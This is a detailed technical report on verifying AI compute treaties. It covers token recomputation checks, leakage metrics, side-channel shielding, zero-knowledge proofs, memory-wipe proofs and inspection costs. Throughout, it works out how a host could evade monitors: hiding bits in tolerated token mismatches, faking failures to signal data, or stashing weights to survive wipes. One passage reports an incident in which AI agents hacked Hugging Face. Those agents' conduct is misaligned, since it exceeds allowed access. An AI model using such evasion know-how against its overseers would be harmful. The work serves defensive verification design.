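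gap = (*s*ᵥ + *r*ᵥ) − (*s*ₕ + *r*ₕ)

Here *s* is the model's score and *r* is the random number. The subscript *v* marks the token the verifier would have picked, and *h* marks the token in the host's record. If the tokens match, the gap is zero. A small gap means the two tokens nearly tied, so rounding could have changed the choice, but a large gap is hard to explain by rounding. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average is higher than honest runs produce.

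The researchers generated about a million tokens in each of nine setups for three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. More than 98% of tokens matched exactly in honest runs. A rule that treated any mismatch as a violation would still reject almost every honest answer, because at a 98% match rate, a 600-token answer contains about 12 mismatches on average.

The method could still distinguish unaltered runs from altered ones. It needed no more than 300 tokens to reliably detect a model whose weights had been compressed to four bits. This kind of alteration matters to a treaty because a host could secretly run a compressed version of the declared model and use the time saved for hidden work. Subtler changes, such as compressing the model's working memory, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. More than 95% of tokens often matched even in runs with minor alterations, so the verifier has to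 combine evidence from many tokens.

Karvonen and colleagues evaluated detection at a false-alarm rate of 1%. At 3,000 checks a day, that rate would produce 30 false alarms daily if each check counted as a separate test. A verifier would need to set a stricter threshold or pool many answers before raising an alarm, but pooling makes a few altered answers harder to detect.

The false-alarm rate also depends on which differences the parties accept as honest. The researchers could reliably detect the smallest changes in the largest model when the equipment matched, but not when they mixed results from two kinds of chip. They also left one widely used software package out of the honest group for that model, because its normal differences were about as large as those from compressing the working memory. A host that used that package could face repeated false alarms, so the parties would have to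 agree on a list of approved software before a trial.

### Tolerance or exact replay

Any tolerance for mismatches gives the host some room to hide information in its answers. If 2% of tokens could each take either of two values without arousing suspicion, the host could hide about 0.02 bits per token. Cankaya cites OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI models and handles about 2 trillion tokens a day. If a tenth of those tokens are in answers, the hidden channel could carry about 500 megabytes a day. At that rate, smuggling out a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would take more than five years, but smaller results could get out much sooner.

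*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* sets a target for recomputation of reducing the capacity of hidden channels below 0.01%. According to the paper, no known prototype had reached this target. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry up to 17 bits, so 0.02 bits per token is about 0.1% of the capacity, or about ten times the target.

Cankaya proposes removing the tolerance. Repeated runs of the same work gave results identical to the last bit as long as the chip model, weights, software versions, batch size and the way the model was split among chips stayed the same. Only the batch size normally changes during operation, so the host would have to log one extra number at each step. Cankaya also built software that imitates the chips' rounding on an ordinary processor. In one test on a four-billion-parameter model, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values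 that Cankaya compared.

Exact replay can also expose some hidden work directly. If the host processes an undeclared request alongside declared ones, the batch size changes, which may change the rounding. But when a model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, batch size did not affect the results. A red team should therefore try hiding work next to long prompts.

Another gap is that some software for compressed models adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, so a chip can't reproduce even its own results. The same problem can occur in training, which Cankaya did not test. Some developers already use reproducible alternatives, though these are sometimes slower. Exact replay also depends on perfect records. Switching between two versions of Nvidia's software changed a model's internal values by 1 to 5%, so a host that forgot to log such an update could fail every later check.

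### What Amodo's pilot could add

Amodo's pilot on a rack of H200 chips combines network taps with DiFR. When Amodo described the pilot in summer 2026, the company was still building the system and gave no detection or mismatch rates.

The pilot could measure what share of a rack's outgoing traffic can be accounted for by recomputation, which the DiFR experiments did not measure. DiFR checks a model's answers, but the working paper notes that much of the traffic on these cables, such as remote logins, file transfers and messages that manage the machines, has nothing to do with inference or training. If recomputation accounts for 95% of the outgoing data, someone could hide far more in the other 5% than in the small differences between tokens. Amodo should report that share alongside its mismatch rate.

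It should also run the rack for long enough to include software updates, hardware failures and changes in demand. Even then, a single rack with one kind of chip is the easy case for DiFR, as the experiment with mixed chips showed.

### Faults and lost records

Rounding is not the only reason an honest host might fail a check. A disk may lose a record, or a stray particle may flip a bit in memory. The working paper separates three kinds of failure:

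| What happens | What it could mean |
|---|---|
| The data is missing or does not fit its commitment | The host fails the challenge outright |
| The data fits, but the rerun gives a different output | False details, a technical fault or undeclared work |
| The computers in the room disagree | The room releases nothing and the parties investigate |

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which describes a way for customers to audit an AI provider, also checks separately whether the record was altered and whether the calculation was right. A matching commitment confirms the first, and a rerun that agrees within the permitted rounding error confirms the second. A trial that reported a single mismatch rate would not show which check had failed.

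Treating every missing record as a violation would be harsh on honest hosts. If an honest host loses one record in 100,000, a verifier that makes 3,000 checks a day would find about 11 missing records a year. The parties could agree to tolerate some failures, but a cheat could then claim that incriminating records were lost. The table shows the effect of this tolerance if the verifier rechecks 0.1% of computations and every failure comes from cheating.

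| Failed checks tolerated | Illicit computations needed for a 90% chance of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2,300 |
| 1 | 3,900 |
| 5 | 9,300 |
| 10 | 15,400 |

Tolerating ten failures therefore lets the host hide nearly seven times as much work as tolerating none, so a trial has to measure how often honest records fail. If they fail once a year, the parties can set a low limit on failures. The limit should also cover failures of the verifier's own machines, which could leak a bit of secret information through each deliberate failure.

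### Error or deception

A failed check does not show whether someone made a mistake or tried to cheat. The working paper calls this the attribution problem and describes two ways it could undermine a treaty. If the parties routinely attribute failures to malfunctions, a cheater has a ready excuse and the threat of detection no longer deters cheating. If they treat every bug as a deliberate violation, the agreement will soon collapse. The paper recommends that the parties agree beforehand on a procedure in which the host reveals more and more information until the cause is clear, but it does not work out the procedure.

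Some causes of a mismatch are easy to tell apart. If the machine in the room made a random error, the mismatch should disappear when another machine repeats the work. If the host logged the wrong software version, every record from that version should fail in the same way, and correcting the entry should fix them all. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* describes a way to narrow down a dispute over a training run. The trainer commits to the model's weights as training proceeds, and the auditor repeats the run. They compare weights at the halfway point, then halfway through whichever half contains the first difference, and so on. In a run of a million steps, they need about 20 comparisons to find the step where the results diverged. They then have to examine only that step, though they may still disagree about why it went wrong.

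For each failed check, a trial should record which test failed, how long the investigation took, what additional data the host had to reveal, and whether both sides accepted the explanation. Cases that nobody could explain need their own category, because counting them as technical errors would overstate both the false-alarm rate and the system's ability to expose deception.

The organizers can measure how often investigators correctly tell accidents from deceptions by secretly planting both. Records of real failures won't work for this because nobody knows the true causes for certain. The organizers should report how many deceptions the investigators mistook for accidents, and vice versa. The red team should see the list of common faults beforehand, since a real cheat would try to make a violation look like one of them.

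## Measuring how much secret information an inspection reveals

A host that fails a check may have to reveal more and more data to explain the failure. Even routine checks bring the verifier's machines close to the host's secrets, so a trial has to measure what secret information leaks as well as which violations the checks catch.

### What a host could lose

The largest secret is the model's weights, which would let a rival run the model without paying to train it. A training method can be just as valuable and may fit on one page. Privacy law may forbid the host to share customers' prompts and documents. Details of the building, such as guard rotations and network layout, would help someone break into the building or its network later.

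*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* assumes the worst about the verifier as well as the host. It treats the verifier as a government working with its domestic companies to steal weights, code and training data, which they could do in several ways.

| Route | Example | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed reports | A verdict or a test score | A fixed format and a limit on the number of reports |
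| The verifier's equipment | A network tap hides data in the timing of its messages | The host copies and re-sends every message |
| Side channels | A computer in the audit room gives off radio signals | Metal enclosures, filters and guards |
| Inspectors | Someone remembers a diagram on a whiteboard | Escorts, and mixed teams who watch each other |

The verifier's equipment is hard to make safe because some of it must handle secret data. A tap could send correct commitments and still hide a message in their timing or in an extra color of light. In the working paper's design, the host converts each outgoing light signal into an electrical one, then sends a fresh light signal in batches or at random moments. A glass splitter returns a copy of the fresh signal to the verifier, who can check that the host changed nothing. The tap also leaves out timestamps, because a tap could hide data in their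 last digits.

Nuclear researchers faced a similar problem with information barriers, which analyze a warhead's radiation in a closed system and show inspectors only a pass or a fail. According to the working paper, these researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The machines that rerun AI work are far more complex, so in the design each side trusts only its own machines.

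### Ways to measure a leak

Channel capacity is the highest rate, in bits per second, at which a channel can reliably carry information. The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives it as

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + *S*/*N*)

where *B* is the range of usable frequencies in hertz, *S* is the power of the signal and *N* is the power of the noise. If a power cable has a usable range of 10,000 Hz and the signal is as strong as the noise, the cable can carry 10,000 bits per second. If the signal is 100 times stronger than the noise, it can carry about 66,600. Capacity limits what someone could send, whether or not anyone has tried.

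Mutual information is the average amount by which an observation reduces uncertainty about a secret. Suppose the verifier thinks the host uses one of eight equally likely training methods, which is 3 bits of uncertainty. If the inspection rules out four of them, 2 bits remain, so the inspection leaked 1 bit.

However, average leakage can hide the risk of a severe leak. A device that reveals an entire 1,000-bit encryption key in one inspection out of ten, and nothing in the other nine, leaks 100 bits per inspection on average. A device that reveals 100 bits of the key every time has the same average. But the first gives the verifier a 10% chance of learning the whole key in a single inspection, while the second leaves 900 bits unknown, far too many to guess.

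Worst-case guessing advantage captures this difference. It compares the verifier's chance of guessing the secret before and after the inspection, assuming the verifier makes the best possible use of the evidence. If the secret is one of 1,000 equally likely passwords, the verifier starts with a 0.1% chance. A yes-or-no answer can at most double it, to 0.2%. In general, a report with *k* possible values can multiply the chance by at most *k*.

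Differential privacy limits what a published result reveals about any one person. The publisher adds random noise, so that including or removing one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^ε, where a smaller ε means more privacy. For example, a host might have to report how many customers used its models for chemistry. With ε = 0.1, the noise would typically shift the count by about ten, which hardly matters if the true count is 5,000. No one could tell from the report whether a particular customer was counted.

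Differential privacy suits statistics about many customers, but it conflicts with a check meant to expose a single false record. If an honest host has a 1% chance of triggering an alarm and ε is 0.1, falsifying one record can raise that chance to only about 1.1%. Differential privacy also doesn't hide the layout of a building.

### How single bits add up

A yes-or-no verdict reveals at most one bit of information. If the verifier expects a pass 99.9% of the time, an honest verdict reveals only about 0.01 bits on average. But a rigged machine in the audit room could produce a pattern of passes and failures that encodes a secret.

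At 3,000 checks a day, the verdicts could carry up to 1.1 million bits a year. The host can reduce this by stopping the checks to investigate after a set number of failures. The working paper recommends such a limit but counts only one bit for each deliberate fault, which is too low because the choice of which check to fail also carries information. With *n* checks and *k* failures, the capacity is the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose *k* checks from *n*.

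| Failures allowed in 3,000 checks a day | Most the verdicts could carry in a year | As plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Any number | 1.1 million bits | 46 pages |
| Ten a day | 34,000 bits | A page and a half |
| Ten a year | 179 bits | 22 characters |

A strict yearly limit is therefore very effective, but accidental faults also count toward it. If the machines have 50 such faults a year, the parties can't set the limit at 10. More reliable equipment helps protect secrets because it allows a lower limit.

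Cankaya and colleagues make a similar calculation for a dishonest host that fakes hardware failures to smuggle out results. The host can convey about 13 bits by choosing which of 8,000 possible tokens to break off an answer at. A cluster of 200,000 chips might have 96 hardware failures a day, so a host that faked that many could convey about 1,000 bits a day.

### A study of side channels

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of leakage through side channels, in this case how much data a host could smuggle past the verifier's network taps. This is the reverse of a verifier stealing secrets, but the same physics limits both. Naci Cankaya wrote the study at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) after a three-week survey of published research.

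Other laboratories had already measured several of the channels.

| Channel | Bits per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic field through a metal cage, 1.5 m | 40 | Measured |
| Power line, using only software that varies a processor's power use | 1,000 | Measured |
| Radio signals from memory chips, through 15 cm of concrete | 100,000 | Measured |
| Ultrasound through air, 6 m | 180,000 | Measured |
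| Voltage signals in cooling water | Hundreds of thousands or more | Calculated |
| Ultrasound through 63.5 mm of steel | 17 million | Measured |

The proposed defenses surround a group of eight racks. A sheet-metal enclosure weakens radio signals and ultrasound, while jammers add noise. Sensors search for hidden transmitters, either while the jammers are briefly off or by subtracting the jammers' known noise. Filters remove unwanted signals from the power cables. Cooling water falls through open air inside a transparent tank, which interrupts sound travelling through the water. Guards and surprise inspections make it risky to hide a transmitter or tamper with the defenses.

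The Shannon–Hartley theorem shows how strong the defenses have to be. To limit a channel with 1 GHz of usable bandwidth to 1,000 bits per second, log₂(1 + *S*/*N*) must be at most one millionth, which means the signal must be about 1.4 million times weaker than the noise. Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by far more than that, but an AI rack needs openings for air, power and optical cables, which make that level of shielding difficult to achieve.

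Power cables show why one layer of protection is not enough. Commercial filters typically let through signals in the kilohertz range, so the 64 filtered power cables in a group of racks could together carry between 640,000 and 4.3 million bits per second. MIRI expects that jamming combined with noise-subtracting sensors would cut the rate to tens of bits per second per cable.

MIRI estimates that with all the defenses in place, the remaining leakage would be a few kilobits per second at most. Researchers have measured the individual channels in the laboratory, but at the time of the study nobody had built the combined defense or had a red team attack it. The study recommends doing both before anyone trusts the design.

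The limit also applies to each group of racks, and a large cluster has many groups. With 72 chips to a rack, 100,000 chips fill about 174 groups. If each group leaked 1 kilobit per second and the signals also got out of the building, the total would be 174 kilobits per second. Every group that runs the model holds a copy of the weights, so each could send a different part. A trial on one group would not measure this combined rate.

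MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group, or about 0.1% to 0.5% of the price of the racks. The range is wide mainly because manufacturers build suitable power filters largely by hand, and the price of mass-produced filters is uncertain. The estimate excludes the cost of guards and inspections. Taking apart ten racks to look for hidden transmitters would destroy or disable tens of millions of dollars of hardware each time.

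A leak of a few kilobits per second may be acceptable when the concern is the host hiding a training run, which needs to move much more data, but it is far too much when the concern is the verifier stealing secrets. According to the working paper, even a leak of a few bits from the audit room could matter, because the verifier's programmable machines there handle weights and customer data. However, the audit room may need only three racks, so the host can guard it much more strictly than the whole building.

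### Why bits misstate the harm

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits. Transmitting it at 1 kilobit per second would take about 250 years. A one-page description of a training method has about 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits, and would take 24 seconds at the same rate.

| Secret | Size in bits | Time at 1 kilobit per second |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 8 trillion | 250 years |
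| A customer's 4,000-token conversation | 64,000 | About a minute |
| One-page training method | 24,000 | 24 seconds |
| Encryption key | 256 | A quarter of a second |
| Six-digit door code | 20 | A fiftieth of a second |

A limit of 1 kilobit per second therefore protects the weights but almost nothing else. Transmitting the weights at that rate would take two and a half years, even if they were compressed to a hundredth of their size. No practical rate limit would prevent the training method from leaking, and it could save a rival months of experiments.

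The sizes in the table can also overstate how much has to leak to cause harm. If a rival laboratory already suspects that the host uses one of two methods, a single bit is enough to reveal which one. The harm from a leak therefore depends on what the verifier already knows, which the host may not know.

A trial could set a separate limit for each kind of secret and have experts rate the damage, as in Field Test 34, where counting exposed secrets proved too crude. For example, a host might accept a leak of a million bits of its model weights but nothing that improves the verifier's chance of guessing its training method. The trial should use invented secrets, because a list of the host's real ones would help a spy.

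### Testing with planted secrets

Before each round of a test, the organizers could give the host a dummy model, an invented training method and fake customer records, each containing a randomly chosen secret. An opposing team would play a dishonest verifier, controlling the verifier's equipment and recording everything that leaves the audit room, including radio signals and timing. At the end of the round, the team would have to state its best guess for each secret and how confident it is in each guess.

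*Beyond Jailbreaking* (2025) tests whether an attacker can talk an AI agent into revealing private information. Its scoring rule counts a leak if the conversation unambiguously reveals the secret, or if the attacker guesses it correctly with confidence above a set threshold. The second condition is important for inspections because the evidence will often be partial. A confident guess can be correct by luck, so the organizers should compare the team's results with those of people who saw none of the evidence.

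The size of the planted secret affects what the test can find. A device that leaks ten bits a round would almost never let the team name a random 64-bit number, but it could let them identify one training method out of 1,024. Long secrets are useful for testing bulk theft, but detecting small leaks requires short ones.

If the team recovers none of 60 long secrets in independent rounds, the true recovery rate could still be as high as 5%, by the same rule as for missed violations. A null result is even weaker evidence when the secrets are short. Suppose each secret has two equally likely values and the team gets 50 out of 100 right, which is no better than guessing. Its true success rate could still be as high as about 59%, which a leak of only 0.02 bits per check could produce. Over 1.1 million checks a year, that leak would add up to about 22,000 bits, nearly the whole page on the training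 method.

A null result also depends on the team's skill. To test that skill, the organizers can add a weak leak of known strength to some rounds without telling the team. If the team misses it, its failure to find other leaks is weak evidence that there are none. The organizers should also keep the recordings, because a real verifier could store its own and analyze them again years later with better tools.

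The computers in the audit room need their own leakage tests. *SNPeek* (Zhang, Cheu et al., 2025) presents a toolkit for measuring side-channel leakage from confidential virtual machines, which use processor features to isolate a program from the rest of the computer. According to the paper, developers lacked a systematic, efficient way to measure and compare such leaks in real deployments. Reporting a trial's leakage in standard units would help later designers as well as the two parties.

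Finally, organizers should interview the inspectors. Before and after a visit, they can ask the inspectors and a similar group that stays outside the same multiple-choice questions about details such as the cooling layout and guard shifts. If the outsiders get 12 of 40 right after the visit and the inspectors get 22, the difference of ten is a rough measure of what the visit revealed. Inspectors loyal to one side might pretend to have noticed nothing, so organizers could pay them for each correct answer.

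### Checks that reveal less

The simplest way to protect secrets is to collect less detail, but this weakens detection. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that the coarse data from power meters and other analog sensors can be an advantage between rival states. Publishing a sensor's design could help show that it cannot send out more information than intended.

Another approach is to examine detailed evidence but restrict what the verifier is told. In *Agentic Witnessing* (2026), an AI auditor reads the host's private files and answers the verifier's true-or-false questions. It can reply only true, false, unsure or error, so each reply carries at most 2 bits. Still, twenty well-chosen questions can single out one item in a million. The paper therefore suggests that the host could approve the questions beforehand.

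*Agentic Witnessing* relies on chips that isolate the auditor's work from the rest of the machine. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, both sides would have to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, and such chips usually offer limited protection against skilled physical attacks. Other methods compute on hidden data, either by splitting it among several parties or by keeping it encrypted throughout. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) notes that both add significant overhead.

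### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a host show a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, the host can prove that an answer came from the model it committed to while keeping the weights hidden. The verifier then doesn't need a machine in the building that can read the host's data, which is the equipment that most endangers the host's secrets.

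Two systems published in late 2026 show how far the overhead of provable inference has fallen. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports FlashProve's overhead. Anthropic suggests that proofs like FlashProve's could help verify limits on the pace of AI development. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a competing system and compares it with FlashProve.

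| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Largest model | 401 billion parameters, 16 billion used per token | 32 billion parameters |
| Overhead compared with inference | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | 111 to 500 MB |
| What one proof checks | One token by default | A whole answer |

The overheads come from different models and software, so they are only roughly comparable. Solberg found that, per token and per parameter in use, FlashProve is about as fast as Sable or faster, though on shorter texts. Proving every answer would be prohibitively expensive for the host with either system, but proving only a random sample keeps the cost manageable. A Sable proof for a request of 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, so the 3,000 daily checks that can rule out a false share above 0.1% would cost about $190 a day. Proofs for much larger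 models would cost more.

Sable's proofs, unlike FlashProve's, are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a few values from the calculation, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a secret model's weights. At 3,000 proofs a day, that would take about a week. Sable is therefore suitable for models whose weights are already public. A trial that tested only a few hundred proofs could easily miss the leak.

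Both systems also replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because a proof needs exact values. In Solberg's tests, the whole-number version had the same most likely token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. Its scores on standard tests were close to the original's, so it can still be a good model. But the host would have to serve that version to its customers. Otherwise the verifier would need to tolerate many mismatches, and the host could hide data in them.

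A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the agreed result, but that result can reveal a secret. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lets an auditor choose test texts after the developer has committed to a model. The developer then proves how well the model predicts them. An unusually good score on a text suggests that it was in the training data, so an auditor who requested enough scores could learn about private documents even if every proof worked perfectly. The parties would need to limit these requests just as they limit verdicts.

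Liang and colleagues measured proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Those times cover the main operations, not a complete proof. The method checks only how a finished model performs, so it cannot show how much computing went into training it.

Proving the training itself is still impractical for large models, because the proof must cover a forward pass, a backward pass and an update for every step. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one step on a small image-recognition network. At that speed, a run of a million steps would take more than 28 years to prove. Checking a claim about training while revealing little secret information therefore still depends on physical sensors or a well-guarded audit room.

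## Measuring downtime, inspector effort and cost

Sensors, guards and audit rooms use the host's computing time, staff hours and money. Lost computing time is the easiest of these to measure. The host loses the most computing time when the verifier asks it to stop all work and erase its machines.

### Proving that a machine is empty

Between steps, a hidden training run has to keep its partly trained weights in the chips' memory or on disk. If the host regularly erased everything and reloaded only models and software it had committed to, the run would have to start again. The verifier can't rely on the host's word, so it needs proof of the erasure.

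samdorey's *Memory Wipes* describes proof of secure erasure, a method Amodo tested in 2026. The host fills the machine's memory with random-looking data that the verifier chooses. If the data fills the memory, there is no room for anything else, so the verifier checks by asking for the contents of random locations. As with sampled records, if the host keeps 1% of the memory for a hidden model, 300 requests expose it about 95% of the time.

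Sending all that data to the machine would be slow. A rack needs about 500 terabytes (TB), which would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit link. Amodo's verifier instead sends a short starting value, and the machine calculates the rest from it. But a cheat could then delete part of the data and recalculate it when asked. To prevent this, each block depends on earlier blocks:

*L*(*n*) = *H*(*n*, *L*(*p*₁), …, *L*(*p*ₖ))

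Here *L*(*n*) is the content of block *n*, and *p*₁ to *p*ₖ are the earlier blocks it depends on. *H* is a hash function, which scrambles its inputs into a value that nobody can predict without doing the calculation. To rebuild a deleted block, a cheat has to work through a long chain of earlier ones, and the verifier sets a deadline too short for that. The method is secure if

*q* < *γ*

where *q* is the number of hashes a cheat can calculate before the deadline and *γ* is the smallest number needed to rebuild a block.

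The processor in Amodo's server calculates 40.9 million hashes a second. With a deadline of one millisecond, *q* is 40,900, and Amodo set *γ* at 65,536. That margin is thin, because a cheat with a processor twice as fast could calculate 81,800 hashes before the deadline. Doubling *γ* would restore the margin, and filling the memory would take only about 13% longer because the work per block grows roughly with the square of log₂ *γ*.

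The machine has to discard most of the blocks it calculates because they are too easy to rebuild. In one of Amodo's examples, it calculated about 2,084 blocks for each one it kept, and would have taken 61 hours to fill 130 GiB. Amodo cut the time by dividing the memory into chunks and filling them in parallel. The company's first published wipe times didn't account for part of the rule about which blocks are safe to keep, and it later issued a correction. A wipe can be faster because it is less secure, so a trial should report the deadline and the assumed speed of the cheat alongside the wipe time.

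### Measured and extrapolated times

Amodo ran the method on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer, and measured hash speeds on a server with H200 chips. It then estimated the time for a GB200, a newer and larger Nvidia system.

| Result | Basis |
|---|---|
| Over 1,900 MB of 2 GB of memory erased on the Raspberry Pi, plus an attached disk | Measured |
| 43 minutes to fill the memory of one GB200 tray, without disks | Scaled up from speeds on the H200 server |
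| 1 hour 35 minutes to fill a 1 TB disk | Measured |
| About 24 hours to fill a GB200 system with 15 TB of disks | Scaled up from that one disk |
| Less than 1 GiB left unerased | Expected |

The 24-hour estimate is the weaker of the two. The disk's advertised speed was 4,000 MB per second, but after about 12 GiB it slowed to between 70 and 180 MiB per second. Amodo multiplied the time to fill one disk by 15, as if the host had to fill the disks one after another. Filling 15 such disks at the same time would take 1 hour 35 minutes, provided the machine could calculate the data fast enough.

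The 43 minutes, on the other hand, probably understate the downtime. They cover filling the memory but not the questions afterward, and Amodo had not yet published a time for those. The host also has to load a stripped-down operating system before the wipe, then restore the normal one and reload its models. Network switches have memory too, and Amodo has not worked out how to wipe it. A trial should measure downtime from the last customer request before the wipe to the first one after it.

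The deadline also adds downtime. According to *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a server can fetch data from another server's memory in one or two microseconds. A one-millisecond deadline is at least 500 times longer, so a host could store the verifier's data on a second machine and keep its hidden model on the first. The host therefore has to wipe all connected machines at once or unplug them from each other. It can't keep half of a connected cluster serving customers while it wipes the other half.

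The unerased remainder would look harmless in a test on one tray, but it could matter in a large cluster. If each tray keeps 1 GiB, about 1,900 trays (about 7,600 chips, at four per tray) could together hold the 2 TB of weights in a trillion-parameter model.

### From downtime to lost capacity

The share of capacity a host loses is the length of a wipe divided by the time between the starts of consecutive wipes.

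| Time between wipes | Loss with a 43-minute wipe | Loss with a 24-hour wipe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3.0% | 100% |
| 3 days | 1.0% | 33% |
| 1 week | 0.4% | 14% |
| 30 days | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| 100 days | 0.03% | 1.0% |

In a cluster of 100,000 chips, a weekly 24-hour wipe reduces computing capacity as much as removing about 14,300 chips would. If the wipe takes 43 minutes, the reduction is equivalent to removing about 430 chips.

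A host that accepts a 1% loss could do the short wipe every three days or the long one every 100 days. The short wipe would interrupt a 12-week (84-day) training run about 28 times, while the long one might not interrupt it at all.

However, the short wipe leaves the 15 TB of disks untouched, and 2 TB of weights fit easily on them. A host could save its progress before each wipe and continue afterward. The 43-minute figure is therefore useful only if the host moves its disks out of the trays and the verifier monitors the connection to them. samdorey leaves the design of such a data center to future work. Rebuilding the storage would be expensive, but it would be a one-time cost, while weekly 24-hour wipes would take 14% of the host's capacity for as long as the treaty lasted.

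Some proposals need much faster wipes. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* suggests wiping memory every few minutes, to erase newly trained versions of a model before the host finishes copying them to its inference servers. At one wipe every five minutes, a 1% loss allows three seconds per wipe. Amodo's estimate is more than 800 times as long, so the proposal would need a different method or would have to wipe only a small part of the memory.

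### The cost of reproducible results

Recomputation can slow the host's chips continuously without visible downtime. Software can make answers reproducible at any batch size by always adding numbers in the same order, but the chip then loses some of the speed it gains by adapting to its workload.

Early software for producing reproducible answers was slow. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the performance loss at about 61.5% for one 2025 implementation and about 34% for a later one. Cankaya cites a loss of about 20% for software from the AI company Thinking Machines. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which a single request that needed a reproducible answer cut the output of a whole batch of 11 requests by 56%.

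Newer software is much faster. *EigenAI* (2026) measured a delay of about 1.8% on Nvidia's Hopper chips, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the overhead as minimal in both training and inference. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison. Software that runs a model normally chooses among several fast routines depending on how busy the chip is, and two routines can round the same sum differently. Detent keeps the fast routines but fixes the few settings that determine which one runs.

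In tests of two models on four H100 chips, Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per word fragment as ordinary software. The reproducible modes built into that software took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. If output falls in proportion, the host loses 4% to 15% of its capacity by using Detent. The upper figure is about the capacity it would lose to a 24-hour wipe every week.

That result also depends on tuning Detent for the host's traffic. Xin and colleagues found that running with settings chosen for one type of traffic could take 4.17 times as long on another. A trial with steady, artificial requests would miss this slowdown. Organizers should run the host's real traffic, including its busiest hours, with and without the verification software.

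*LLM-42* proposes to limit the slowdown by making only some answers reproducible, which can save a host money. That approach doesn't suit random checks, because the host must not know beforehand which answers the verifier will pick. *CoRun* (2026) works best when every answer has to be reproducible. It raised output by 15% to 324% over earlier reproducible software, but that comparison doesn't show how much slower it is than ordinary software.

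Cankaya's method of recording batch sizes barely slows the host, but the software that repeats the rounding for the verifier is still an unoptimized prototype. The trade is attractive because slow verifier software affects only the sampled answers, while a slowdown on the host would affect every answer.

Some hosts may want reproducible results even without an agreement. DeepSeek uses them to find faults in training, and Xin and colleagues report a training run that collapsed with ordinary software but stayed stable with Detent. A trial should attribute to the agreement only the slowdown beyond what the host had already accepted for its own reasons.

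### Inspectors and investigators

The IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. That is an average of about 2.3 per facility, with cameras and seals used to monitor sites in between. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has about 100 inspectors worldwide. These counts don't show how long each visit took, so an AI trial should record person-days for both the inspectors and the host's staff.

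A treaty between two rivals could need far more people per site. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time. Under the 1987 missile treaty, 30 American inspectors lived beside the Soviet factory at Votkinsk for 13 years, or 390 person-years. Four data centers staffed the same way would need 120 inspectors, more than the chemical weapons organization has.

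Pay is another problem. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Thirty inspectors would cost $3.9 million a year at $130,000 each, or $15 million at $500,000 each. Most of them could be guards and technicians who check cables and seals, but the people who judge whether an unfamiliar program is permitted would probably have to come from the AI industry.

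An investigation at OpenAI in summer 2026 gives an idea of what a serious alarm might require. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, looked into an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked the company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the resources it used:

| | |
|---|---|
| Investigators | 3 |
| Days on site | 2 planned, 6 used, over three visits |
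| OpenAI researchers interviewed in some depth | 9 |
| Free use of OpenAI's models | About $400,000 |
| Payment to METR | None |
| First visit to publication | Four weeks |

The investigators spent at most 18 person-days on site, so the computing cost at least $22,000 per person-day. They needed the computing because the records were too long for people to read, and AI agents did most of the reading. METR also had to ask for higher usage limits, which OpenAI raised tenfold in two steps. Human effort alone would therefore be a poor measure of an investigation's cost.

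Investigating one alarm a week that needed this much work would take a data center 936 person-days on site and about $21 million of computing a year. Most alarms should be easier to explain, but halving the number of false alarms could still save more than any reduction in the sensors' price. A trial can show this only if it records the cost of each investigation.

### Adding up the bill

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* expects governments and companies to accept verification if it costs less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the cost of the monitored hardware. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* sets a stricter limit of under 5%, ideally under 1%, for the taps alone. These limits are judgments about what people would tolerate and are not based on surveys or negotiations.

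If a data center with 100,000 chips costs $5 billion and lasts five years, losing 1% of its capacity for all five years costs $50 million. This estimate values lost computing at the price of the hardware. A host whose customers want more computing than its chips can supply would lose more.

| Item | Share of $5 billion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **One-time** | | |
| Taps where cables leave the site | Under 0.01% | Cankaya |
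| Optical taps inside the site | 0.2–1.5% | Cankaya |
| Parts for side-channel defenses | 0.1–0.5% | MIRI |
| One-week shutdown for installation | 0.4% | Assumed |
| **Recurring, over five years** | | |
| Weekly 43-minute wipe | 0.4% | Amodo's estimate |
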